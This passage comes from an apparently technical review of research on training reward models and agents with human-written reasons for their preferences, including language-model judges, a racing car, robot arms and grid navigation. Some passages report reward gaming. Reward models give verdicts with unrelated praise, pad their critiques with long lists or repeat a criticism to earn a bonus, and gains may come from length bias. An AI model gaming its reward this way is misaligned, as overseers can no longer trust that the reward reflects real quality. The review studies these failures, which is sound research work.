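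| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

(The paper's text claims more than seven points on JudgeBench for both models. Its own figures give 9.1 for the smaller and 6.3 for the larger.)

On JudgeBench, the larger model improved from 76.2% to 95.2% on code and from 65.6% to 73.4% on knowledge, but stayed at 82.1% on maths. During training, the two rewards led to almost the same accuracy in predicting human choices, so learning the evaluators' reasons hardly helped the model predict which answer similar evaluators would choose. It helped on other questions, perhaps because the model had learned to look for specific errors.

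The team also used the two larger reward models to train a language model, and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. On creative writing, the score was 41.1% before this training, 62.0% with the verdict-only reward model and 69.1% with the one that had learned from reasons. On difficult prompts of other kinds, the difference was smaller, 19.1% against 21.2%, and the error ranges overlap. The creative-writing result is especially relevant because it shows a better reward model improving behaviour on a task without a clear measure of success. However, a language model judges the benchmark, so the result doesn't directly show that people would prefer the new texts.

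Rationale consistency for the larger model also rose, from 25% before any training to 37% after training with reasons. Verdict-only training lowered it to 21%, so the gap between the two kinds of training is 16 percentage points, more than the 12-point rise. On the separate creative-writing examples, the new reward mostly prevented a decline. Consistency there was 24% before training, 17% after verdict-only training and 25% after training with reasons.

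Training also changed the kind of reasons the model gave. Before training, about 18% of them praised one answer without comparing it to the other. After training on verdicts alone, 62% did, which suggests that the model often picked a winner and then praised it. With the combined reward, such reasons almost disappeared, partly because the human lists contain only problems, so praise matches nothing in them and adds no reward.

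The paper calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model whose goals differ from its developers' and that behaves well in training to avoid being changed. Nothing in these experiments points to hidden goals. The models found shortcuts that earned the same reward, and "right for the wrong reasons" describes this well enough.

### Two further tests

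Another Alibaba team, working at about the same time, also found that human reasons helped. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first checked whether a language model could recognise good reasons without human help. They labelled 49 machine-written critiques by hand as right or wrong. When asked directly whether each critique was right, GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels 49% of the time. When it compared each critique's main points with the human evaluators', agreement rose to 86%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the human text contained information this model couldn't easily supply itself.

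Their method, RM-NLHF, gives a right verdict a reward of 1 and adds a bonus if the main points of the model's reasons overlap enough with those of the human reasons. Unlike the Qwen team's reward, which multiplies scores together, this one is always above zero for a right verdict. They had human reasons for about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, a second model predicted the bonus, and it kept learning during training to keep up with changes in the reward model's writing.

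They report that the bonus raised the average score of a model with seven billion parameters from 61.6% to 64.8% on seven benchmarks. However, the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain appears to be 1.9 points, not 3.2. On the three benchmarks of writing quality, the gain was between 0.4 and 2.0 points. They also trained one language model with each reward model and asked four other language models to compare the results. The language model whose reward model had learned from human reasons won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%.

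The paper also reports three problems with the method. When the bonus depended only on how many human points the model covered, the model learned to produce very long lists of criticisms. In long training runs, it kept repeating the same criticism. When half of the pairs had human reasons and the other half had only verdicts, the model did worse than when it was trained on verdicts alone. The paper attributes this to mixing two reward scales. The poor result with mixed data is a practical difficulty because most preference datasets have no written reasons.

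*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent replication. It trained two small base models with several of these methods and tested them on the same seven benchmarks. Its 60,000 pairs included 12,000 from *HelpSteer3-Preference* with human reasons. The table shows the average scores.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
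| Copying human reasons | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdict only (GRPO) | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In Li and colleagues' comparison, neither of the earlier methods clearly beat verdict-only training. Rationale consistency matched it on one base model and scored 0.8 points lower on the other. But it trained on only a fifth of the pairs, because it needs human reasons for every pair. The comparison doesn't include a verdict-only model trained on the same 12,000 pairs, which would show whether the reasons made up for the missing data. RM-NLHF used all the pairs and scored 0.3 points higher than verdict-only training on one model and 0.2 lower on the other. Li and colleagues were promoting their own method and may have put less effort into tuning the others, so these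 results are more a reason to doubt the size of the earlier gains than a refutation of them.

Their method, EnGRICH, learns from the human reasons how to write a checklist for any pair of answers. A larger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human justification into a few key points. A second model then learns to write such points from the prompt and the two answers alone, which means it can also write them for the 48,000 pairs without human reasons. A third model marks whether the reward model covered each point correctly ($m$ points), left it out ($u$) or got it wrong ($e$). The score is

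$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If the reward model covers three points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong, $q$ is $6/9$, or about 0.67. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a fixed multiple of $q$. If all the verdicts for a pair are wrong, the reward model revises one of them, and for this it is given the checklist but not the human choice.

EnGRICH scored about three points higher than verdict-only training on both base models. Its ablations on Gemma3-12B suggest that human reasons were a useful starting point, but that the gain depended on extending them to other pairs and correcting them with ordinary preferences. When Li and colleagues used checklists only for the pairs with human reasons, the average fell to 67.4%, the same as with verdicts alone. In the full method, the model that writes the checklists is first trained on human reasons, then keeps adjusting so that its checklists favour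 right verdicts over wrong ones. When they stopped its training after the first stage, the average fell to 66.7%.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of human justifications from none to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preferences, and found that performance improved with more justifications. This is fairly direct evidence that the reasons helped. But each added justification also came with a checklist from Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the ones being trained, so some of the improvement may have come from information that Qwen3.7-Max added about what makes a good answer.

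They also trained a language model with each reward model. On Arena Hard v2 (apparently the creative-writing part), the language model scored 19.2% when the reward model was trained on verdicts only, 18.9% with rationale consistency and 21.4% with EnGRICH. This smaller experiment therefore didn't reproduce the seven-point gain in creative writing that the Qwen team reported for rationale consistency.

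### Why the results disagree

The 2024 and 2026 findings can both be true, despite appearing to conflict, because the studies used different baselines. The baseline model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* wrote no reasons, while the one in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* wrote reasons but was rewarded only for its verdict. The first result suggests that imitating human explanations works worse than answering directly. The second suggests that if a model is going to explain itself anyway, rewarding it for making the right points helps.

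How a method uses the justifications probably matters a lot. A model that copies a justification has to learn its wording, order and spelling mistakes along with its content, and the verdict is only a small part of the text. The 2024 results fit this explanation, since the model improved as the target became shorter. Matching the justification's points instead of its text removes most of the problem, because the model can use its own words and order. It can also mention something no evaluator noticed, although this may push a matching reason further down the list.

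The best evidence for this comes from the *EnGRICH* comparison, which tested copying and rationale consistency with the same 12,000 pairs, base models and benchmarks. Copying scored 4.5 points lower than rationale consistency on Qwen3-4B and 1.4 points lower on Gemma3-12B. The difference between copying whole texts and matching their points therefore doesn't depend on comparing a Llama model on one benchmark with a Qwen model on another.

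That comparison still changes both the training method and how the human text is used. Copying is supervised learning, in which the model imitates text that somebody else wrote. Rationale consistency uses reinforcement learning on the model's own judgments, and also rewards the verdict. Supervised learning can't fully explain the 2024 result, because the model that learned only the winner's number was also supervised and did better. But none of these experiments used reinforcement learning to reward close imitation of the human wording, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from splitting the text into points.

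The effect depends partly on the base model. Training to copy human reasons made Qwen3-4B a worse judge but improved Gemma3-12B by two points. Imitating short human comments may do more harm to a model that already judges well in its own style.

The benchmark may explain part of the 2024 result. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA later called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models. In its maths questions, for example, the correct and incorrect answers present their final result in different formats, so a model can score well by preferring the right format. Most of the Pairwise Justifier's losses were in maths and code, which makes the six-point gap weaker evidence that the justifications did harm, although they may have.

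RM-Bench and JudgeBench have a different limitation. According to the RM-NLHF paper's survey of benchmarks, their labels rest on verifiable correctness, such as whether a program works. Reasons that point to specific errors should help a reward model judge correctness. Benchmarks of writing quality are a better guide for fuzzy tasks, and results on them are mixed. RM-NLHF gained at most two points in its authors' own tests, and EnGRICH gained two to five points over verdict-only training.

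The Qwen team's filter would also remove much of what people write about a fuzzy task. Among the Minecraft justifications, it would probably keep a complaint that a player used the wrong blocks for a village house, because that is a specific problem someone can check. It would remove praise for a player who explored a lot, as well as a remark that one waterfall looked more beautiful, even if that was the evaluator's real reason.

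## Can a reason show an acting agent which part of its behaviour mattered?

A reward model for an acting agent has to score every step, so a reason helps only if some procedure connects it to particular steps or features of the behaviour. Researchers have used reasons to give some preferences more weight than others, to find the moment or feature an evaluator meant, and to define a direction in the model's internal representation. Each approach has beaten preferences without reasons in some test, but often people picked the reasons from a menu or a program generated them. Two of the studies below trained agents on free text from groups of 20 or more people. Agents learned better in both, although in one the advantage was clear only when people were told how to write their comments.

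### Learning the wrong feature

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of causal confusion. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model can predict every choice from colour alone. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may score the small one higher.

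They tested this with a simulated arm and two cubes. In one version the reward model took camera images as input, and the larger cube in the picking task was always red. A Bradley–Terry model trained on that task picked the right attempt in 83% of new pairs with the same colours, but in 17% when the colours were swapped. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model had learned to prefer red cubes.

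More comparisons don't necessarily help. Holk and colleagues cite experiments by Tien and colleagues in which irrelevant features and larger models caused this confusion even with thousands of preferences. When Hwang and colleagues increased the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, the extra pairs had the same overlap between size and colour, and their baseline models improved only slightly.

### Reasons that change the strength of a label

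A developer can use a reason to change the label $\mu$ in the preference loss. Standard training sets $\mu$ to 1 whenever the evaluator chose $A$, however good or trivial the reason. A soft label, such as 0.75, records a weaker preference.

The cross-entropy loss shows what a soft label does to the scores. Let $d$ be the score difference $R(A) - R(B)$ and $p$ the Bradley–Terry probability that the evaluator prefers $A$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $d$ is $p(1-p)$, so the derivative of the loss for one comparison is

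$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dd} = -\mu(1-p) + (1-\mu)p = p - \mu$$

The loss is lowest where this is zero, which means $p = \mu$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d^* = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

| Label for the preferred clip | Score difference that fits it best |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 1 | no limit |

With a label of 0.75, training moves the gap toward 1.10. With a label of 1, $p - \mu$ is negative for any finite gap, so every update widens the gap, though by less as $p$ approaches 1.

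Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, use soft labels to teach a simulated racing car to stay off the grass. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

1. A neural network learns to predict what the car will see next, using recordings of 600 drives. This gives the researchers a learned simulator, or world model.
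2. A person drives in the learned simulator for about five minutes and sometimes leaves the road on purpose.
3. The person judges pairs of 20-step clips from these drives, and a reward model learns from the answers.
4. The car plans its driving with both models. Every four steps it simulates 15 candidate action sequences and starts the one with the highest predicted reward.

In the third step, the person first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is, that clip wins with a label of 1. If both are safe, the person chooses the better one, which wins with a label of 0.75. Two unsafe clips count as a draw. The justification is therefore a yes-or-no answer about each clip's safety, with no written explanation.

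DROPJ gives safety priority by weakening all the other preferences, while a safety preference keeps the same label as any preference in standard training. If the score gap for driving faster is limited to about 1.10 and the gap for staying off the grass has no such limit, a plan that gains some speed by cutting across the grass will usually score worse than one that stays on the road.

The paper presents this priority as a theorem, but the proof is an argument about training when the model is undecided. When the model gives both preferred clips a probability of $p = 0.5$, a safety preference pushes the scores with a force of 0.5 and an ordinary one with 0.25. At $p = 0.95$, the safety preference pushes with only 0.05, while the ordinary one pulls them back with 0.20. The argument is a good reason to expect safer driving, but the experiments are better evidence of it.

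Kazantzidis and colleagues measured how the car drove, not how accurately the reward model predicted people's choices. After 500 comparisons, the car trained with justifications (DROPJ) spent less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, whether draws were allowed (p = 0.02) or not (p = 0.004). It also earned a lower return than the plain-preference car trained with draws (p = 0.006), because it slowed down for corners. The return mainly rewards covering new track, so there is a trade-off between speed and staying off the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest plain preferences for a race and DROPJ for a city centre.

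These p-values come from ten test drives of each method's best model, so they reflect variation between drives, not between evaluators. Only two people supplied judgments, and they were judging safety on a simulated road, which is much easier to agree on than the beauty of a waterfall. When the second person repeated the DROPJ labelling, the resulting car stayed off the grass completely and earned a similar return. Among the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 with at least one unsafe clip and 22 of the 97 in which both clips were safe.

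A comparison took 7.9 seconds on average with the extra justification questions and 7.4 without them, so the questions add about four minutes to an hour of labelling.

The labels also limited the damage from some mistakes. When the researchers changed the answers for 60% of the pairs in which both clips were safe, the DROPJ car's performance fell less than the others', because those answers could only move a label between 0.25 and 0.75. Wrong answers about safety were much more harmful. DROPJ still performed fairly well when 10% of the safety answers were wrong, but failed above 15%.

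In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the person named the most serious problem from a fixed list, and each problem had its own label strength. In a test with potholes but no other cars, when the label strength was 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the two values reversed the result.

With other cars on the road, the priorities were harder to separate. Lowering the label for car crashes to 0.98 led to more crashes, as expected, but also to slightly more pothole hits, because collisions pushed the car into potholes. Lowering the label for ordinary preferences to 0.75 no longer improved safety in every respect. Some of those preferences were against clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but hadn't yet hit it, so weakening them also weakened useful warnings.

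The strength of a label doesn't indicate when the car touched the grass. The reward model has to infer that by comparing many clips, which is feasible when a clip lasts 20 steps. A five-minute waterfall attempt lasts 6,000 steps, and the model would still have to infer which of them mattered even if the label for the whole attempt were stronger.

### Reasons that pick out a feature or a moment

Peng and colleagues' method, pragmatic feature preferences, narrows the search by asking about features directly. People say which features matter and then compare the two items on each one. In the mushroom example, a chef could prefer one mushroom overall and also mark it as better on taste. Hwang and colleagues point out that a designer has to define the features beforehand. The method had also been demonstrated only in limited settings such as linear bandits, where an agent makes a single choice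 and the reward is a weighted sum of features, so those experiments don't test a policy that acts over many steps.

PREDILECT, the method of Holk and colleagues, also needs a list of features, but evaluators can write whatever they like. In the experiment with a robot moving among people, the features were distance to the goal, distance to people and speed. The method used GPT-4 to identify which of these features each justification mentioned, whether the evaluator approved of the robot's behaviour, and whether the feature's value was high or low. For example, GPT-4 converted "Did not hit a human" to "distance to human, positive, high".

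A program then searched the preferred clip for the short stretch where the robot was farthest from people. Holk and colleagues call such a stretch a highlight. Training raises the reward for positive highlights ($h^+$) and lowers it for negative ones ($h^-$), while still fitting the preferences:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{preferences}} - \alpha_+ \sum_{l=0}^{L} \lambda^l r(h^+_l) + \alpha_- \sum_{l=0}^{L} \lambda^l r(h^-_l)$$

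Here $r(h_l)$ is the score of the step that comes $l$ steps before the end of the highlight, $\lambda$ gives earlier steps less weight, and the two $\alpha$ values set how much the highlights count. (The paper prints the two extra terms with the opposite signs, which would punish the good moments if the weights are positive. Its text makes clear that this isn't the intention.)

The search can find the right feature at the wrong moment. Someone who writes that the robot didn't hit anyone is probably thinking of a time it passed close to a person, but the program picks the moment when the robot was farthest from people, perhaps while crossing an empty part of the room. The reward model may still learn that distance is good, but it learns nothing specific about how to pass someone in a tight space.

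Two groups of 20 people took part, and each person judged 20 pairs. When people in the PREDILECT group had a preference, they explained it 61% of the time. The policy trained on their preferences and reasons settled at a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the policy trained on preferences alone. This is some of the most direct evidence that free-text reasons can improve an acting agent. However, the PREDILECT policy also benefited from the designers' list of three relevant features and a program that measured them. Nobody tested how much the list would have helped without the text.

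GPT-4's reading matched a human reader's 86% of the time on the features, 77% on approval or disapproval, and 80% on high or low value. About 12% of the features it reported weren't in the text. It had the most trouble with speed, since the robot should reach its goal quickly but also make people feel safe. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

Holk and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program played the evaluator. On two standard control tasks, policies learned faster from 200 comparisons with reasons than from 400 without. In Cheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, the policy's final reward was 2,378 with both preferences and reasons. With reasons alone, it was 635 after 200 comparisons and 968 after 400, so the reasons didn't replace the preferences. But the program's reasons were always about forward speed, which is most of what Cheetah rewards, and human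 reasons rarely match a task's reward so closely.

*Tell my why* (2024) does not need a list of features. The evaluator marks the steps in both clips that mattered for the choice. To use these marks, the method calculates how sensitive the predicted reward is to small changes in the state or action at each step, by adding up the absolute values of the gradients for that step. A high total means that the reward model currently relies heavily on that step.

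Training then combines three losses:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{preferences}} + 0.25 \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{marks}} + 0.1 \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The loss for the marks is high when the model relies on steps the evaluator didn't mark or ignores steps they did. The sparsity loss is high when the model relies on many steps. A mark doesn't indicate whether the step was good or bad, so the model still has to learn this from the preferences. In the waterfall example, a mark on the last few steps would direct the model to the final picture, and the preference would show which picture was better.

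A program took the place of human evaluators in this experiment. It compared clips using the true reward and marked the steps that most influenced an already trained policy. When the program made no mistakes, agents trained with marks had a higher average reward in all three tasks, but the difference was clear only in Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop. Agents with and without marks eventually reached the same reward, so the marks affected only how fast they learned. When the program simulated human errors, the marks helped in some cases and didn't reduce performance in the others. The result is encouraging, but human evaluators would have to decide which steps mattered without a fully trained policy to consult.

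In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) collected written comments from people and used them to label individual states. The evaluators watched and criticised one attempt at a time, so their comments aren't reasons for preferring one attempt to another. The language model GPT-4o turned each comment into a list of good and bad states, and the reward model learned from these lists.

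In the main experiment, an agent moved around a grid with furniture on it and tried to follow a path that only the evaluator could see. If the evaluator wrote "Go above the clock", GPT-4o labelled the square above the clock as good. For each square, the reward model kept a beta distribution over the probability that the square was on the path. This began as Beta(0.5, 0.5), with a mean of 0.5. One good label changed it to Beta(1.5, 0.5), with a mean of 1.5/2, or 0.75. The agent then took the route with the highest expected reward.

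The study had 26 participants and about 50 runs for each type of feedback, with four rounds of feedback per run. The table shows how often the agent then followed the path exactly.

| Feedback | Exact path |
|---|---|
| True reward for each state visited | 25.0% |
| Text, with instructions on how to write it | 25.5% |
| Text, without instructions | 0% |
| Sentiment of the text | 0% |
| Preferences between two attempts | 0% |
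| True total reward for the attempt | 0% |

Following the path exactly is a strict test. Measured instead by the number of wrong steps, text without instructions did about as well as preferences. Text with instructions was clearly better (p < 0.0025) and reduced the error to about a third of its starting value. The gap between text with instructions and its sentiment alone also matters for the Minecraft data, because Milani and colleagues analysed only the sentiment and length of those justifications.

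The instructions told people to refer to furniture or step numbers and to avoid comparing the attempt with earlier ones. Without these instructions, people wrote comments such as "This is not even as good as the initial one", which GPT-4o couldn't interpret because it was given only the current attempt. The Minecraft evaluator's comment that a player visited more new places "than before" may have caused the same problem. Nobody told the Minecraft evaluators to write for a program, so their justifications may be more like the comments written without instructions. Newer language models could probably recover more from them. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that two models more recent than GPT-4o reduced the agent's error by a further 23% and 30%.

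After a single comment, the agent trained on text with instructions made fewer mistakes than the one that received the true reward for every state it visited. The true reward covers only places the agent has been, whereas a person can point to a better place it hasn't tried. Evaluators can also do this when they justify a preference, for example by saying which blocks the losing player should have used.

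In another test, an agent had to make an orange X on one side of a Rubik's cube. It succeeded after ten comments, while an agent trained on a hand-written reward got stuck with three of the five squares right. An evaluator could see that the agent was stuck and tell it which square to change next. In all these tasks, though, the evaluator knew exactly what the result should be. Someone judging a village house might see that it looks wrong without being able to say which block to move.

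### Reasons as directions in the model's representation

ReCouPLe, a method by Hwang and colleagues, uses embeddings instead of a list of features or a search for a moment. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a trajectory. A trained network turns each trajectory into an embedding $\phi$, and a fixed language model, T5, turns the task description and the evaluator's reason into embeddings $t$ and $u$ of the same length. The reward is the dot product $\phi \cdot t$, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

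ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's embedding into the part that lies along the reason and everything else:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $R_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel} \cdot t$ and $R_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp} \cdot t$.

Take embeddings with only two numbers, and suppose an evaluator prefers waterfall A because its picture shows the whole waterfall. Let this reason have the embedding $u = (1, 0)$ and the task $t = (0.8, 0.6)$. (The numbers are invented.)

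| Attempt | $\phi$ | $R_{\parallel}$ | $R_{\perp}$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Difference | | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model uses only the total difference of 2.2, so its loss would be the same if the whole difference came from the height of the waterfall. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the 1.6 along the reason, which gives a loss of 0.18. It also adds a penalty for the remaining difference, here $0.6^2 = 0.36$ before weighting, so training pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for this pair. Another term stops $R_{\parallel}$ from taking over the whole reward, because the rest may contain other information the task needs.

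This version is called ReCouPLe-EC. A looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, lets the rest of the reward differ but encourages a larger difference in the part tied to the reason. It suits data in which people have many different reasons, since two attempts will often differ in other ways that matter.

Even when a reason names the right feature, the model can place a different one along the corresponding direction. T5 has learned how people use the word "larger", but the network that represents trajectories still has to learn what larger cubes look like. If the larger cube were red in every comparison, the network could place colour along the direction for "larger" and still satisfy all the losses. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained on several tasks at once. The larger cube was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, but the reason was always that the cube was larger, so only size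 could explain both sets of choices along the same direction. The reason helps partly by indicating that the two comparisons have the same explanation.

They compared ReCouPLe with models trained on preferences from one task or from all of them. They also adapted pragmatic feature preferences into a simpler method that uses the same reasons. It trains the reward model to score the preferred trajectory higher on the part of the reward tied to the reason, but doesn't restrict the rest. The table gives the average share of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly after the colours were swapped. In the rows for object data, the model received the size, colour and position of each cube instead of an image.

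| Training data | Preferences, one task | Preferences, all tasks | Simpler use of reasons | ReCouPLe-EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, object data | 68.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Four tasks, object data | 80.6% | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Two tasks, images | 38.9% | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% |
| Four tasks, images | 32.3% | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% |

The paper's headline claim is that ReCouPLe achieves up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of the baselines when conditions change. That ratio matches the result for picking with two tasks and object data, where ReCouPLe-EC scored 82% and a model trained only on picking scored 54%. A fairer comparison is with the model trained on preferences from both tasks, which scored 60%, for a ratio of about 1.4.

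With four tasks and object data, the average advantage over preferences alone shrinks to 1.5 percentage points. The extra tasks gave the model more comparisons in which size and colour varied separately, so the reasons were less necessary. With four tasks and images, the reasons helped a lot, but the simpler method already provided about two thirds of the gain.

A second experiment tested whether the learned reward carries over to a new task. Hwang and colleagues trained on pushing an object, pushing it with a wall in the way, and picking it up and placing it with a wall in the way, then tested on picking and placing without a wall. ReCouPLe-EC judged 66% of the new pairs correctly and ReCouPLe-IC 63%, compared with 55% for both multi-task baselines. The improvement is modest, given that guessing gives 50%, but policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards reached up to twice the baselines' performance.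 In the tests with swapped colours, policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained with the baselines' rewards.

A program generated all the reasons. In the main cube experiments, every reason was the same short sentence about size. In the second experiment, the program broke the true reward into components, such as holding the object firmly, and chose one at random, with higher odds for those that contributed most to the winner's lead. This is essentially the model of human explanations that Basu and colleagues used, so the reasons were informative by design.

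ReCouPLe still works when the wording of reasons varies or when some pairs have no reason. With 16 ways of saying that one cube was larger, accuracy on picking with swapped colours rose from 82% to 87%. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, it was 78%. But the language-model method RM-NLHF did worse when only some comparisons had reasons than when it was trained on verdicts alone.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable, and a wrong reason could be harmful under ReCouPLe-EC, the strict version of their method. If an evaluator preferred a waterfall for its framing but wrote about its height, ReCouPLe-EC would tend to attribute the choice to height and push the contribution of framing towards zero, whereas a preference without a reason would leave both explanations open.

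Before ReCouPLe could use the Minecraft justifications, someone would also have to split each one into atomic reasons and decide which of them explains the choice. ReCouPLe uses one direction per comparison, and a single embedding of a whole justification would blend its praise and criticism.

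## Can a written reason improve a policy directly?

Researchers can train a policy on written reasons without first converting them into scores. The policy can revise its work in response to a comment and learn from the revision, or it can learn to predict the comment itself. Both approaches have improved language models, which are policies whose actions are words, but in most of the experiments another language model wrote the comments. The Minecraft justifications are harder to use this way because they tend to give the reason a player lost but not what it should have done instead.

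### Revise, then imitate

The revision approach goes back to a 2022 report that Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) expanded in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises a Reddit post, and a person comments on the summary's most important shortcoming.
2. The model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five new versions.
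3. The model estimates how likely each version is to have dealt with the comment, and the highest-scoring version wins.
4. GPT-3 learns to write the winning version from the post alone.

The last step leaves out the comment, so the trained model has to produce the better summary without one. Human evaluators then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

| Method, with 5,000 training examples | Preferred to the human summary |
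|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the original summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |
| Revisions, plus a preference model that picks the best of 64 | 50.8% |

The revisions' lead over human summaries is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. The last row comes from a separate evaluation, but it is the most relevant to the Minecraft proposal. Comments and preferences together did better than either alone, which suggests that they contain partly different information. But each annotator compared two summaries and then commented on a third, so the comments weren't justifications for the preferences.

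In a further test, evaluators preferred the model's revised summary 59.4% of the time when it revised without a comment and 63.9% of the time when it had one. About two thirds of the improvement over an even split therefore came from rewriting alone. The comment had a larger effect on whether the model fixed the flaw the annotator had pointed out, which it did 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on rewrites made without comments, so it can't show how much of the 31.3% depends on what people wrote.

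Picking the best of the five versions raised the figure from 63.9% to 69.1%, but the method of picking was weak. The model's choice beat a random version 56% of the time, while the longest version did so 65% of the time. Evaluators may have preferred longer summaries, so some of the gain may have come from length.

The kind of comment also seemed to matter. With only 100 comments, the 2022 version beat its starting model, but the 2023 version did worse than its own. Scheurer and colleagues think the source of the comments may explain this. In 2022 they wrote the comments themselves and often said what the new summary should include. In 2023 crowd workers wrote the comments, which were more varied.

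Revision also requires a model that can act on a comment. In a test where the model had to remove up to three named words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and a model with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time. Language models have become much better since then, but a Minecraft agent that can't build a wall still can't build one when an evaluator tells it to, so there is no revision to learn from.

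### Adding a reward to the revision

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, reads a comment on its answer and tries again. Depending on the second answer's reward, training then makes that answer more or less likely as a response to the original question.

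The size of the update depends on what the second answer is compared with. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right twice, for an average reward of 0.25. After reading the comments, it gets all eight right. The usual GRPO calculation subtracts the average reward of the second answers from the reward of each one, which gives $1 - 1 = 0$, so the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first answers instead, which gives $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The update then shrinks to zero only when the model no longer needs the comment. They also tried training only on correct revisions, much as Scheurer and colleagues did, but this worked less well, perhaps because the model then learns nothing from failed revisions.

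The table shows how well each model did on its first answer, without comments. In the second column, a control, the model practised revising and was rewarded for both answers, but did not learn to give the revised answer straight away. The models in the last column learned to predict the comments.

| Test | Reward only | Practice at revising | Learning from revisions | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
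| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37% | 35% | 80% | 88% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 13% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| MATH500 (trained on the DAPO problems) | 53% | 52% | 55% | 57% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

Practice at revising usually didn't improve the first answer much, except on Binary Matrix. The gains from comments were large on the logic puzzles and the stories but small on the maths and on WritingBench, which contains kinds of writing the model hadn't practised. When Song and colleagues replaced each comment with only a statement of whether the answer was correct, learning from revisions worked less well, so the content of the comments mattered.

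These results are encouraging for fuzzy tasks, which include writing a good story. But language models scored the writing, and a model with 235 billion parameters wrote all the comments for a learner with eight billion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problem. An evaluator who watches two Minecraft videos may have no comparable knowledge to pass on. The method also needs a reward for each revision, which a judge or reward model has to supply on a fuzzy task.

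Instead of copying the whole revision, other recent methods train the model without the comment to match the probabilities it gives to words when it sees the comment. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, varied the extra information the model saw, again using a language model as the critic. Training with a critique that followed the model's reasoning step by step led to scores 16.1 percentage points higher than training with a right-or-wrong reward, and 5.3 points higher than training with a full reference solution. Their analysis suggests the critique worked better because it changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had gone wrong. The Minecraft justifications that Milani and colleagues printed give no times, so they are much less useful for finding the faulty steps.

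Users' own messages can serve the same purpose. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on what users write next in a conversation. If someone asks for a friendly email and then asks "What is 27\*4?", the second message has nothing to do with the email, and the method produced almost no training signal from it. Irrelevant text in a written justification would therefore do little harm, though a relevant comment that was wrong could still mislead the training.

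### Learning to predict the reason

The last column of Song and colleagues' table comes from a method that doesn't use revisions to correct the first answer. The model tries to earn rewards as usual and, as a side task, predicts the comment that each of its answers will receive. The training objective is

$$\text{objective} = \text{expected reward} - \lambda \times \text{prediction loss}$$

where the prediction loss is the cross-entropy loss on the words of the actual comment, and $\lambda$ sets how much the side task counts.

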